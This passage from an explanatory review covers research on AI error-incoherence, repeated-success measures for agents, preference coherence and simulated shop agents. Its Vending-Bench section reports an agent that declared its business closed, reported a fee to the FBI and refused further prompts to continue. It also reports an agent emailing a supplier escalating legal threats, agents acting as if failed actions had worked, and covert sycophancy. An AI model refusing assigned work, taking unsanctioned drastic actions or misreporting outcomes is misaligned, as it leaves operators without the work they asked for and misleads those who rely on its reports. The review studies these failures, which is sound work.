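Dividing the variance by the error leaves *q*, so in this case error-incoherence equals accuracy.

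| Share of runs right | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.1 |

A model whose success rate improved from 0.1 to 0.9 would become nine times as "incoherent" with no change in its variance, because its error would shrink from a large one that was mostly a steady mistake to a small one that was mostly variance. Its outcome consistency, by Rabanser and colleagues' formula, would be 0.64 before and after. A rising incoherence ratio therefore need not mean less reliable behaviour.

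RobertM, a writer on the LessWrong forum, makes this objection in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which makes almost no errors but has an error-incoherence close to 1.

The ratio is more useful for comparing groups with the same total error, because any difference in the ratio must then come from the variance. With more than two options, the ratio also depends on which wrong answers the model gives. For example, a model that gets a four-option question right on 40% of runs has an error-incoherence of 0.4 if it picks the same wrong option on all the other runs, and 0.6 if it spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options.

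### Long runs and larger reasoning budgets

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025. They used four kinds of task:

- GPQA, a set of hard science questions
- MMLU, which tests general knowledge
- SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes problems in real software and automated tests check the result
- questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected

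They collected at least 30 samples for each question. For GPQA and MMLU they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance comes from the prompt rather than random sampling. For these questions they mainly used a probability-based version of the calculation, but squared error gave a similar pattern.

Questions that led to longer reasoning or more actions also led to more incoherent errors. This result was not guaranteed, although one commenter on RobertM's post called it trivially obvious because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. Harder tasks can also produce more mistakes that repeat across runs, and in the two-option example, the ratio falls as accuracy falls.

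Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question at the median length to separate length from difficulty. On GPQA and SWE-bench, the longer runs had similar accuracy to the shorter ones but substantially more incoherent errors. Since accuracy was similar, the longer runs probably disagreed with one another more.

Developers can also set a reasoning budget, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. On GPQA, larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The reduction was much smaller than the gap between short and long runs.

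These findings concern different questions, so they need not conflict. The comparison of short and long runs shows only a correlation, because nobody chose which runs would be long. For example, misreading a question may cause a model both to write more, as it runs into difficulty, and to give an unusual answer. Similarly, the patients who stay longest in hospital are often the sickest, but an extra day of care may still help them.

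In the budget comparison, the researchers chose the budget and gave the model the same questions each time, so the change in budget probably caused the change in results. The comparison doesn't show which part of the longer reasoning helped, since the companies don't publish how their budgets work.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the long runs. On many questions, a short plausible argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one could support several. The questions themselves would then cause longer runs to spread over more wrong answers, regardless of the model. In the four-option example, this spread raised the ratio from 0.4 to 0.6 without changing accuracy.

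Hägele and colleagues conjecture that larger budgets help because they allow better backtracking and error correction. They looked for evidence by measuring how often the word "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's transcripts, relative to the length of the reasoning. On GPQA, they found no clear relation between this frequency and error-incoherence. On MMLU, a higher frequency went with higher error-incoherence, which they suggest might indicate overcautious self-review.

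The word is a poor measure of correction, since Kang and colleagues found that reasoning models mostly use reflection to confirm an answer they already have. A larger budget might also help simply by giving the model room to finish a long calculation.

### The dispute over intelligence

The hypothesis was originally about intelligence, and the evidence on that is mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate than smaller ones on both easy and hard questions. Their errors were less incoherent on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

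Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they got better at heading for the right place on average before they got better at reaching it reliably.

RobertM argues that the paper emphasises the results that suit its story. For example, as Google's Gemma 3 models got larger, their error-incoherence fell on four of five question groups and rose slightly only on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein replied that error-incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in both the survey and the small networks. He called the overall relation complex and the link with task length extremely robust.

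The link with length appears across very different tasks. The evidence for a link with intelligence comes mainly from a small survey, an artificial exercise and noisy results for the hardest questions, which is not enough to support the original hypothesis. Hägele and colleagues call that relation inconsistent in their revised summary.

The exchange also changed the terminology. In its reply, the team accepted that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency". *The Hot Mess of AI* now uses "error-incoherence", while the abstract in its conference listing has "incoherence". The team pointed out that the measure doesn't cover how few errors a model makes or whether the errors within one transcript are related. The measure also doesn't cover whether a model's preferences fit together.

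Variation isn't always a fault, either. Another commenter noted that the best strategy in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, is to play at random, because an opponent can exploit a predictable player. This would matter for anyone applying the measure to negotiation or creative writing, but it doesn't undermine the results on questions with one right answer.

*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that one ratio can lump several causes together. An agent may lose track of an instruction, fail to look up a fact, or weigh the considerations badly. The post proposes restoring the relevant information just before the decision and checking whether the agent's behaviour improves. It reports no data, though Wu and colleagues' reminders work in a similar way. Rereading its own record could help an agent that has forgotten an instruction, but it can't supply a fact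 the agent never looked up.

### Forcing a model to keep thinking

Researchers can also make a model reconsider when it would otherwise stop reasoning. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three small DeepSeek reasoning models on three sets of maths problems. Whenever a model was about to end its reasoning, the software added the word "Wait" and made it continue.

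Accuracy rose at first and then fell as the reasoning got longer. The smallest model got 82.2% of GSM8K problems right with its ordinary reasoning, which averaged 385 tokens. It got 87.3% right at about 1,100 tokens, but 70.3% at almost 16,000.

Its answers also varied more. At each stage, Ghosal and colleagues sampled several final answers from the same reasoning and measured their variation with entropy. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 with ordinary reasoning to 2.79 at about 6,100 tokens. Separate runs would vary at least as much on average, since their reasoning would differ too.

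Ghosal and colleagues suggest that greater variance explains both the rise and the fall in accuracy. In their simplified model, answers are points on a line and the reward is highest at the right one. Suppose the model's average answer is 2 units from the right one, and the reward follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. The average reward is then

- 0.054 if the model always gives its average answer
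- 0.121 if its answers have a variance of 3
- 0.088 if they have a variance of 15

Some scatter helps because a few answers now land near the right one. Too much scatter sends most of them far away.

On this basis, Ghosal and colleagues call the early gains largely an illusion, but the GSM8K results make that doubtful. The model started with 17.8% of its answers wrong, so to gain 5.1 points it had to correct at least 29% of them. Random changes would rarely produce the right number and would spoil many answers that were already right, so the first few "Waits" probably did prompt some useful work.

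The later decline is better evidence against forced reconsideration. When Ghosal and colleagues split about 16,000 tokens across separate attempts and took a majority vote, the same model scored 10.1 points higher than with ordinary reasoning. One long chain of the same total length scored 11.8 points lower. Majority voting also outperformed debate in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

All three models were small, and Hägele and colleagues note that inserted "Waits" may not resemble natural overthinking. An inserted "Wait" may also lead a model to change an answer it was about to give, as a user's "Are you sure?" often does. This could be why forced reasoning increased variation while larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced variation's share of the error.

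### Averaging, voting and actions that can't be undone

Hägele and colleagues found that ensembling, which combines several answers to the same question, reduces variance more dependably. They had o4-mini answer each GPQA question 320 times, giving a probability for every option each time, and averaged these probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged together, while bias stayed the same.

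For example, suppose a model gets a two-option question right on 60% of its runs:

| Answers averaged | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.09 |

Groups of 16 answers agree closely with one another, but the steady part of the error is untouched.

A majority vote picks one option instead of averaging them, so it can also change the bias. With enough samples, a vote on this question would almost always return the right answer. But in the earlier example of a model that is right 40% of the time, voting over 101 samples would raise bias² from 0.72 to about 1.92.

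Both methods are hard to use when an agent acts in the world. For example, a shop's agent can't issue a customer five different refunds and then keep the most common amount. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent usually can't return the world to its earlier state, and that variance tends to build up over a run unless something corrects it.

A scaffold could instead sample five proposals and choose one by vote before the agent acts. That would work well for setting a refund amount, but less well for choosing each step of a long task. One good plan might amend an order, and another might cancel it and place a new one. If a separate vote decided each step, the agent might amend the order and also place a new one, leaving the customer with two. Running several copies of the agent in a simulated shop avoids this problem, but only if developers can make the simulation faithful to the real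 shop.

Hägele and colleagues expect other kinds of error correction to reduce variance as ensembling does. Reflection might be one of them, but their experiments don't test this directly.

### Agents that have to succeed every time

Tests of agents often report two measures of repeated success. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) sets out that pass^k = *p*^k if each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*. In three attempts, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time would then have a 51% chance of succeeding every time (0.8³) and a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

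*WRIT* (2026) gives the usual way to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* attempts. With four successes in five attempts and *k* = 3, the estimate is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. The final score is the average over all tasks.

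*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 simulated office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted every task 20 times, and software checked whether the final records were correct. The last column below, calculated from the other two, gives the average success rate on tasks the model failed at least once.

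| Model | Average success (%) | Tasks completed all 20 times (%) | Success on the other tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 47.5 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 46.9 | 21 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 17.6 | 48 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 | 10.9 | 46 |

If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of completing each task, it would complete about 0.03% of them 20 times in a row. It actually did so for almost half, because some tasks are much easier for it than others. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had almost the same average success rate, but Astra succeeded every time on more than twice as many tasks. A business that needs the same request handled the same way would do much better with Astra, which a ranking by average success wouldn't show.

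If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, these figures also limit how much of the error can come from variance. For a single task, variance's share of the error equals the success rate, as in the two-option example. Across many tasks, that share can't be higher than the average in the last column. Variance therefore accounts for at most 21% of Astra's error, 36% of Opus 5's and 48% of Kimi-K3's, so more than half of each model's error was steady. This differs from Hägele and colleagues' summary, which describes errors on long tasks as mostly variance. However, pass-or-fail scoring treats different failures as the same, so the true share of variance could be higher.

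Li and colleagues attribute about 80% of failures, on average, to how agents used their tools, and 97% for Astra. Often an agent failed to recover from an error message or an unsuccessful search, and sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked. Since these agents already had the external feedback in their text, a review step that compared each action with its reported result might catch some of these failures.

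Other tests show similar gaps between succeeding once and succeeding every time. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' scores were two to three times lower when all three attempts had to succeed than when one was enough. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that agents passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time. Most of the variation came from a minority of tasks.

Such measurements can be unstable. In one round of tests in the same study, a Claude Sonnet model's results varied on 25.3% of 87 tasks. In a separate round on 50 of those tasks, with the same settings, its results varied on 46.0%.

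Some failures hardly vary between runs. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests data analysis in several stages, 11 of the 13 agents had no task in the "divert" group that they got right on all three attempts. The failures recurred from one attempt to the next, so taking more samples from the same agent would do little to help.

A scaffold can make a model succeed more consistently on tasks it can already do some of the time. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models, each in two scaffolds, five times on each of 17 engineering problems. The scaffolds improved on single-pass coding mostly by making models succeed more often on problems they had already solved at least once. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in a scaffold called OpenHands, reached a pass^3 of 78.8%. OpenHands lets a model run its code and read the results, so external feedback probably contributed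 at least as much to this gain as the model's own review did.

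## Whether reasoning makes preferences fit together

Measuring error-incoherence can't reveal circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. To find these, researchers compare a model's choices with one another. One recent study did this with reasoning switched off and then on.

### Asking a model to choose

In a forced choice, the model reads two options and has to name one. A single answer is weak evidence of a preference, because it may be due to random sampling and many models favour an option for its position in the list. Researchers often repeat the question, swap the order in half of the trials, and record each option's win rate, which is the share of trials in which the model picks it. If a model picks a bicycle over a laptop in 9 of 10 trials when the bicycle comes first and in 7 of 10 when it comes second, the bicycle's win rate is 16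 out of 20, or 80%.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices to study language models' preferences among 510 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They concluded that the models' preferences are stable and transitive and can be represented by a utility function, and that larger and more capable models have more coherent preferences. If they are right, a model might acquire coherent preferences by becoming more capable, without reviewing its choices.

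Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of answers is too easy a test of coherence. They wanted to know whether the preferences carry over to new cases. For example, someone who would take a used bicycle over a laptop should also take a better bicycle over the same laptop. If they don't, their preferences conflict, even if each choice looks reasonable on its own.

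### Seven steps from worse to better

To build the test, Ajayi and colleagues started with 181 outcomes from 12 of Mazeika and colleagues' categories. For each outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 identified a property that made it more or less desirable, then wrote three worse versions and three better ones. Ajayi and colleagues call each set of seven a ladder. A ladder about a bicycle, for instance, might start with one whose brakes are failing and end with a new one built to last. This produced 146 ladders. Human reviewers picked out 35 that needed revision, GPT-5.5 checked whether all 146 ran from worse to better, and 100 remained.

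The researchers paired every step of every ladder with the same 30 comparison statements and asked the model which state of the world it would prefer. They ran each pair 20 times, 10 in each order. That makes 7 × 30 × 20 = 4,200 questions per ladder, or 420,000 per model.

Each ladder and comparison statement together give a curve of seven win rates. The curve passes the main test, strict monotonicity, if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. Here are two invented curves:

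| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First curve | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 90% | Pass |
| Second curve | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 45% | 75% | 90% | Fail |

The second curve fails because the model chose step 4 in 10 of 20 trials and step 5 in only 9. A model's score is the percentage of its 3,000 curves that pass.

The 16 model configurations in the study averaged 59.5%. A curve fails if the win rate drops at any of the six steps up the ladder, so even a small chance of a drop at each step makes many curves fail. If that chance were one in twelve and independent at each step, about 59% of curves would pass (0.917⁶). Seven different win rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 tries, so even the lowest scores are far from random.

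A failed curve also doesn't always mean that someone could exploit the model. If the model prefers step 5 to step 4, step 4 to the laptop, and the laptop to step 5, its preferences form a cycle that a trader could exploit with a money pump. But if the win rate against the laptop dips from 95% at step 4 to 90% at step 5, both steps still beat the laptop and there is no cycle. The models ran at temperature 0, but the rounding differences that Thinking Machines described could still change the answer when two options are nearly tied, causing a dip of one answer in 20.

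Strict scoring doesn't fully explain the failures, though. When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time on average. They could recognise an improvement when they saw both versions, but their choices didn't reliably reflect it when they compared each version with something else.

### The same models with and without reasoning

Six models answered the questions both ways. The table gives percentages of curves. A curve "clearly rises" if the win rate tends to increase along the ladder by more than chance would explain, according to the Jonckheere–Terpstra test.

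| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Clearly rises, reasoning off | Clearly rises, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

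Five of the six models scored higher on the main test with reasoning, but all the large gains came from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family. Opus improved by 4.1 points and Nemotron by 2.1, while GLM-4.5 lost 8.8.

Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning mattered more than size. Nano, the smallest model, did better with reasoning than the standard model did without it. Mini beat the standard model both with and without reasoning, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, reached 60.0% without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply grow with scale, contrary to Mazeika and colleagues. They speculate, but didn't test, that distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, may itself make preferences more coherent.

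The last two columns make the benefit of reasoning less clear, because a curve can pass without rising. If a model prefers the comparison statement to all seven steps in every trial, every step has a win rate of zero and the curve passes. A flat curve like this may be sensible, since even an excellent bicycle needn't be preferable to a cure for malaria, but it doesn't show whether the model prefers a better bicycle to a worse one. With reasoning on, the share of curves that clearly rose fell for every model in the table. Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the main test and also some of the flattest curves.

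For a rough estimate of how much this could matter, suppose that every curve without a clear rise was flat enough to pass. Removing those curves leaves the ones that clearly rise and never fall. For Nano, their share goes from 11.4% without reasoning to 35.0% with it, so most of its gain remains. The gain shrinks from 20.2 points to 7.9 for Mini, and from 17.3 to 6.4 for the standard model. The other three models get worse, by 1.4 points for Opus and more than 12 for Nemotron and GLM-4.5. This assumption is probably too harsh, since some of the curves without a clear rise must have failed. But we can't tell from the table alone how much of the improvement came from weighing the options more consistently and how much from choosing one side so firmly that the ladder no longer affected the choice.

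The token limits also differed between models. With reasoning on, the GPT-5.4 models could write at most 150 or 200 tokens, while the others could write up to 3,000. The scoring left out trials with no readable answer, so if the limit cut off some long deliberations before the model answered, the GPT-5.4 scores would overrepresent comparisons that were easy to settle.

### Did reasoning uncover preferences or create them?

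Ajayi and colleagues think that reasoning brings out preferences a model already has rather than building new ones, because it helped much more on some topics than on others. On ladders about life and species, GPT-5.4's score rose from 56% to 90% with reasoning, but on religion it rose only from 7% to 10%. Mini gained 28 points on global politics but only 7 on personal freedom. They argue that if reasoning created coherence, it should have helped most on the topics where the models were least coherent.

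Among the GPT-5.4 models, Nano started with the lowest score and gained the most. Ajayi and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning partly makes up for a small model's limited capacity. That is plausible, but it means they treat the size of the gains as evidence for one reading when they compare topics and for the other when they compare models, so the argument can't do much to decide between the two.

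The evidence on topics is also very limited. Of the 100 ladders, only one was about religion, three were about personal freedom, and four were about life and species. The religion ladder gave each model 30 curves, so GPT-5.4's rise from 7% to 10% means three curves passed instead of two.

Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models do badly on religion and personal freedom because people disagree about these topics in the text the models learned from. They add that noise would have spread the failures evenly over all topics. That doesn't follow, because noise changes a choice most easily when the options are nearly equal, and a model may well have weaker preferences on contested topics. A model that chooses one option 99% of the time will seldom show a dip by chance, while one that chooses it about 50% of the time often will. Random variation could therefore produce more failures on religion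 than on endangered species.

Some steps in the ladders may also change more than the intended property. GPT-5.5 judged each step ten times for this, and only 9 of the 146 ladders clearly passed at all six steps. Another 115 were inconclusive, and the researchers kept them unless they failed a different check, so at most nine of the final 100 ladders had clearly passed this one. An "improved" religious outcome might introduce something else that a model reasonably dislikes, and a dip at that step would then not be inconsistent. But every model for which the researchers report direct comparisons agreed with the intended order at least 90% of the time, so badly ordered ladders can't explain most of the failures.

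### Why another study found coherence growing with capability

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, reached a conclusion closer to Mazeika and colleagues'. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose, so the choice had a small consequence for the model. One set of tasks consisted of 200 questions, mostly from Quora, which made 900 pairs. The other was drawn from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic work assignments.

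They then counted how often a model's choices among three tasks formed a cycle. On the Quora questions, cycles became rarer as models scored higher on a general capability index (r = −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line fall). Some of this correlation came from models that favoured an option because of its position, and leaving out the six most biased models weakened it to −0.60. Leaving out seven models weakened the GDPval correlation to −0.25, which could easily be chance.

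Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include every model, because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever causes it. This is fair from a user's point of view. Suppose an agent always picks the first of two options. If it is shown A before B, B before C, and C before A, it will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A. A trader who controls the order can then exploit it as easily as if its preferences were circular.

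But cycles can also become rarer without any change in how a model's preferences fit together. Suppose a model ranks A above B and B above C, but sampling makes its choices partly random, so it picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. The odds multiply, so it picks A over C about 69% of the time. If a researcher asks once about each pair, the three answers will form a cycle 22% of the time, even though the underlying ranking is coherent. If the preferences are stronger, at 80%, 80% and 94%, cycles fall to under 8%. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had stronger preferences, which could explain much of the fall in cycles.

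Reasoning could also explain some of the trend with capability, which is partly a comparison of models that reason with models that don't. Eleven of the 20 models used reasoning on at least some questions, and they averaged about 42 on the capability index, while the other nine averaged about 26. The reasoning models had much less position bias on average. Given two equally attractive Quora questions, a typical reasoning model would pick the one in its favoured position about 63% of the time, and a typical non-reasoning model about 79%. For GDPval tasks, which have longer descriptions, the figures are about 64% and 92%. Wang and colleagues left six models out of the Quora analysis because of strong bias, and none of the six used reasoning.

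This is some evidence that reasoning reduces position bias, but it is weaker than a comparison of the same model with reasoning on and off, because the two groups of models also differ in age, developer and training. Any of these might reduce position bias.

The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Wang and colleagues looked for full cycles across models of very different ability. Ajayi and colleagues counted every dip and based their conclusion about scale mainly on three models in one family. Llama-3.1-8B has the lowest capability score of Wang and colleagues' 20 models, yet it scored slightly higher on the ladders than GPT-5.4 did with reasoning.

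Coherent preferences also aren't always ones that a user would want. All 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the user might not like. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids unwelcome truths without flattering anyone. A model that always did this would have very consistent preferences in that respect.

### How position and context enter the measurement

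Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied choices that models make without reasoning. Twelve models chose between investments described only by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk, so the choice could be treated as a standard problem in economics. The models had to answer with a single token. For the seven models with published weights, the researchers could read the strength of a preference directly from the scores the model gave the two answers.

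The models were very coherent in some ways. When one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk than another, every model ranked it higher. Their choices among three investments seldom formed cycles. Eleven of the models scored at least 0.957 out of 1 on this measure, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

The same models did badly when Buchanan and Foster changed details that shouldn't affect a choice. A model offered two identical investments should choose each position half of the time, but several of them, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, chose the same position almost every time. Adding a third investment that was worse than both others also changed how often the models chose one of the original two over the other.

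A model can score well on avoiding cycles and still have severe position bias, because Buchanan and Foster remove the bias before they look for cycles. They present each pair in both orders and average the results. Suppose a model picks investment X 80% of the time when it comes first and 35% of the time when it comes second. In log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, these are about +1.4 and −0.6. Their average is +0.4, a mild preference equivalent to choosing X about 60% of the time. But an agent at work sees the options in only one order, and this one would usually choose whichever came first. Wang and colleagues left position bias in when they counted cycles, so their measure is closer to what an agent would do in practice.

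The score for ignoring a worse third option penalises models with strong preferences, because it falls as the change in log odds grows. If a developer doubled all the gaps between a model's internal scores, every ranking would stay the same, but each change in log odds would double and the model would look less coherent. Of the models whose internal scores were available, Llama-3.1-8B responded least to differences between investments and scored highest, at 0.920, while Gemma 4 responded most and scored lowest, at 0.122. Some of that difference reflects only how decisive the models are, but some of it is real, since a large change in the odds can reverse a close choice.

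Buchanan and Foster acknowledge that none of this tests the effect of reasoning. They measured the preference a model shows when it answers immediately, and they leave open whether that preference persists after longer deliberation.

### Reasoning about a choice and reconciling several

In all three studies, the model made each choice without seeing the others. When GPT-5.4 reasoned about step 5 of a ladder, it could not see what it had decided about step 4. Reasoning could make its choices fit together only indirectly, for example if the model arrived at the same standard each time and applied it more carefully. A person might similarly decide in each of ten shops, separately, that comfort matters more than price.

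A fuller kind of reflection would involve showing the model its conflicting choices and asking it to resolve them, which is close to what philosophers call seeking reflective equilibrium. None of the three studies tried this, so their results are not evidence for or against it.

To find out whether a model's preferences had changed, researchers would have to ask again in a fresh conversation, with and without a note of what it had decided. Counting cycles before and after would not be enough, because a model that has just read its own contradiction can easily write down choices that agree. Researchers would also need to include sets of choices that were already consistent, because a model that assumes there is a conflict could make them inconsistent, just as models often change right answers to wrong ones when a user asks them to reconsider. Finally, they would have to repeat the procedure,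 since two runs could each remove a cycle by reversing a different choice.

Researchers would also need a simple control in which they ask the model the same questions again in one conversation, without asking it to reconcile its answers. Its earlier answers would still be in context, so it might repeat them without any reflection. Reconciling would have to improve consistency more than this control does.

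Developers can also use conflicts between choices to train a model. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that their ladders could supply a reward for coherence, and they point to others who have already trained models for consistency to make them less sycophantic. Buchanan and Foster report a detailed example with Llama-3.1-8B. They first set a target preference, in which the value of an investment is

value = expected return − β × (variance + expected return²)

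where variance is the standard deviation squared, and a larger β means a stronger dislike of risk. They trained one version of the model with β = 0.0001, which is almost indifferent to risk, and another with β = 0.0045. Take a safe investment that returns 8% with a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 40%. With the lower β, their values are about 8.0 and 11.8, so the model should choose the risky one. With the higher β they are about 7.3 and 4.2, so it should choose the safe one.

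The training also included penalties for inconsistency. One applied if the model's preference changed when the two options swapped places. Another was for choices that didn't add up. If the model favours A over B by 1 unit of log odds and B over C by 2, it should favour A over C by 3, and the penalty grows with the distance from that figure. In the results, 1 is a perfect score:

| | Before training | Trained with β = 0.0001 | Trained with β = 0.0045 |
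|---|---|---|---|
| Treats identical investments alike | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Avoids cycles | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Ignores a worse third option | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |

Position bias almost disappeared from both versions, but the risk-averse version became worse than the original model at avoiding cycles and at ignoring a third option. Five of the 120 groups of three investments now produced a cycle. When Buchanan and Foster trained a model towards the same β without the full set of penalties, it avoided cycles almost perfectly (0.999) but was much worse at ignoring a third option (0.587). Reducing one kind of inconsistency seems to have slightly increased another.

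The penalty on cycles may never have been active. Buchanan and Foster left out any penalty that had no matching training examples, and the examples they list don't include groups of three linked choices. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether penalising cycles works.

The training succeeded in its main aim, since both versions closely followed the researchers' chosen β on new pairs of investments. But the two versions would make opposite choices between the safe and the risky investment above, while being nearly equally coherent. The researchers, not the model, chose the preference that the others had to fit. The investments were also all described by two numbers, from which a consistent agent's choice can be calculated. Nobody has a formula like this for training a shop's agent to weigh a customer's distress against a refund policy.

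## Long-running agents observed at work

Companies have let language-model agents run shops and carry out research, work that rarely comes with a formula or an answer key, and some have published accounts of what happened. *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, describes seven office vending machines where agents decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use. The company later opened a shop in San Francisco. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders gave the agent running it $100,000, a credit card and two human employees to manage.

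These accounts cover conditions that most experiments leave out. The agent works for weeks, its customers respond to it, and it can't recover an item it has sold at a loss. But each shop runs only once, so nobody can see what the same agent would have done on a second run or without a new tool. The companies also tend to change several things at once, and they choose which episodes to publish. The accounts can therefore show that a failure happens, and sometimes what ended it, but they are weak evidence of how common the failure is or which change prevented it.

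### A simulated vending machine

Researchers can run a simulated business more than once, though it is less realistic than a real one. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent had to find wholesalers with a search engine, order by email, and instruct a second agent to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A language model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated each day's sales from the prices, the weather and the day of the week.

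The software showed the agent only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, though the agent could save notes and look them up later. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages but ended early if the agent failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score was net worth, meaning cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock. Each model had five runs, and one person did the same job for five hours.

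| | Average net worth | Net worth in worst run | Fewest items sold in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

Sonnet's average net worth was more than twice the person's, but it increased its net worth in only three of five runs, while o3-mini did so in four. An owner who could run the business only once might reasonably have preferred o3-mini. There was only one human run, so we can't tell how much people's results vary.

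Many of the failed runs began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent treated the goods as delivered. It told the second agent to stock the machine, and the second agent reported an error because the goods were due later that day. The agent only had to wait and check again, but it took the error as a sign of a larger problem and tried to solve that.

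The error report was accurate external feedback, but it showed only that the goods were missing, not why. In its shortest run, Sonnet also misread the rules and assumed that ten days without sales would end the business. It declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Whenever the software prompted it to continue, it refused on the grounds that the business no longer existed. Most of these steps follow reasonably from the belief that the business had closed, so checking each step against the previous one wouldn't have helped much. The agent needed to check the original belief against its stock.

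Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake. It checked for a delivery once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It then emailed the supplier every day threatening legal action, at first with 30 days' notice and eventually with one second's notice.

Recovery was rare. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash announced that its business had failed and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. More than 800 messages after the announcement, it reread a delivery email and noticed that the date was later than its attempt to stock the machine. It restocked and made some sales. The software had only prompted it to continue, so the correction came from the agent's own review of evidence the environment had supplied. This single case shows that the information needed for recovery could be in the agent's record long before the agent used it.

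Backlund and Petersson argue that memory limits didn't cause the breakdowns. Across nine models, they found almost no correlation (0.167) between the day an agent's 30,000-token window filled up and the day it stopped selling. Sonnet, for example, kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window was full. This is good evidence that a full window doesn't trigger an immediate collapse, but it doesn't rule out forgetting, because an agent starts to lose old information only once the window is full. GPT-4o mini did worse with larger windows than with smaller ones, which is better evidence against forgetting.

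The agents also made poor use of their notes. Sonnet wrote a long summary each day, noting whether the day had been good or bad, but never looked them up again. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing the summaries may still have helped Sonnet reason, as a chain of thought does. But once a summary had dropped out of the context window, it couldn't affect Sonnet's decisions.

### How newer models compare

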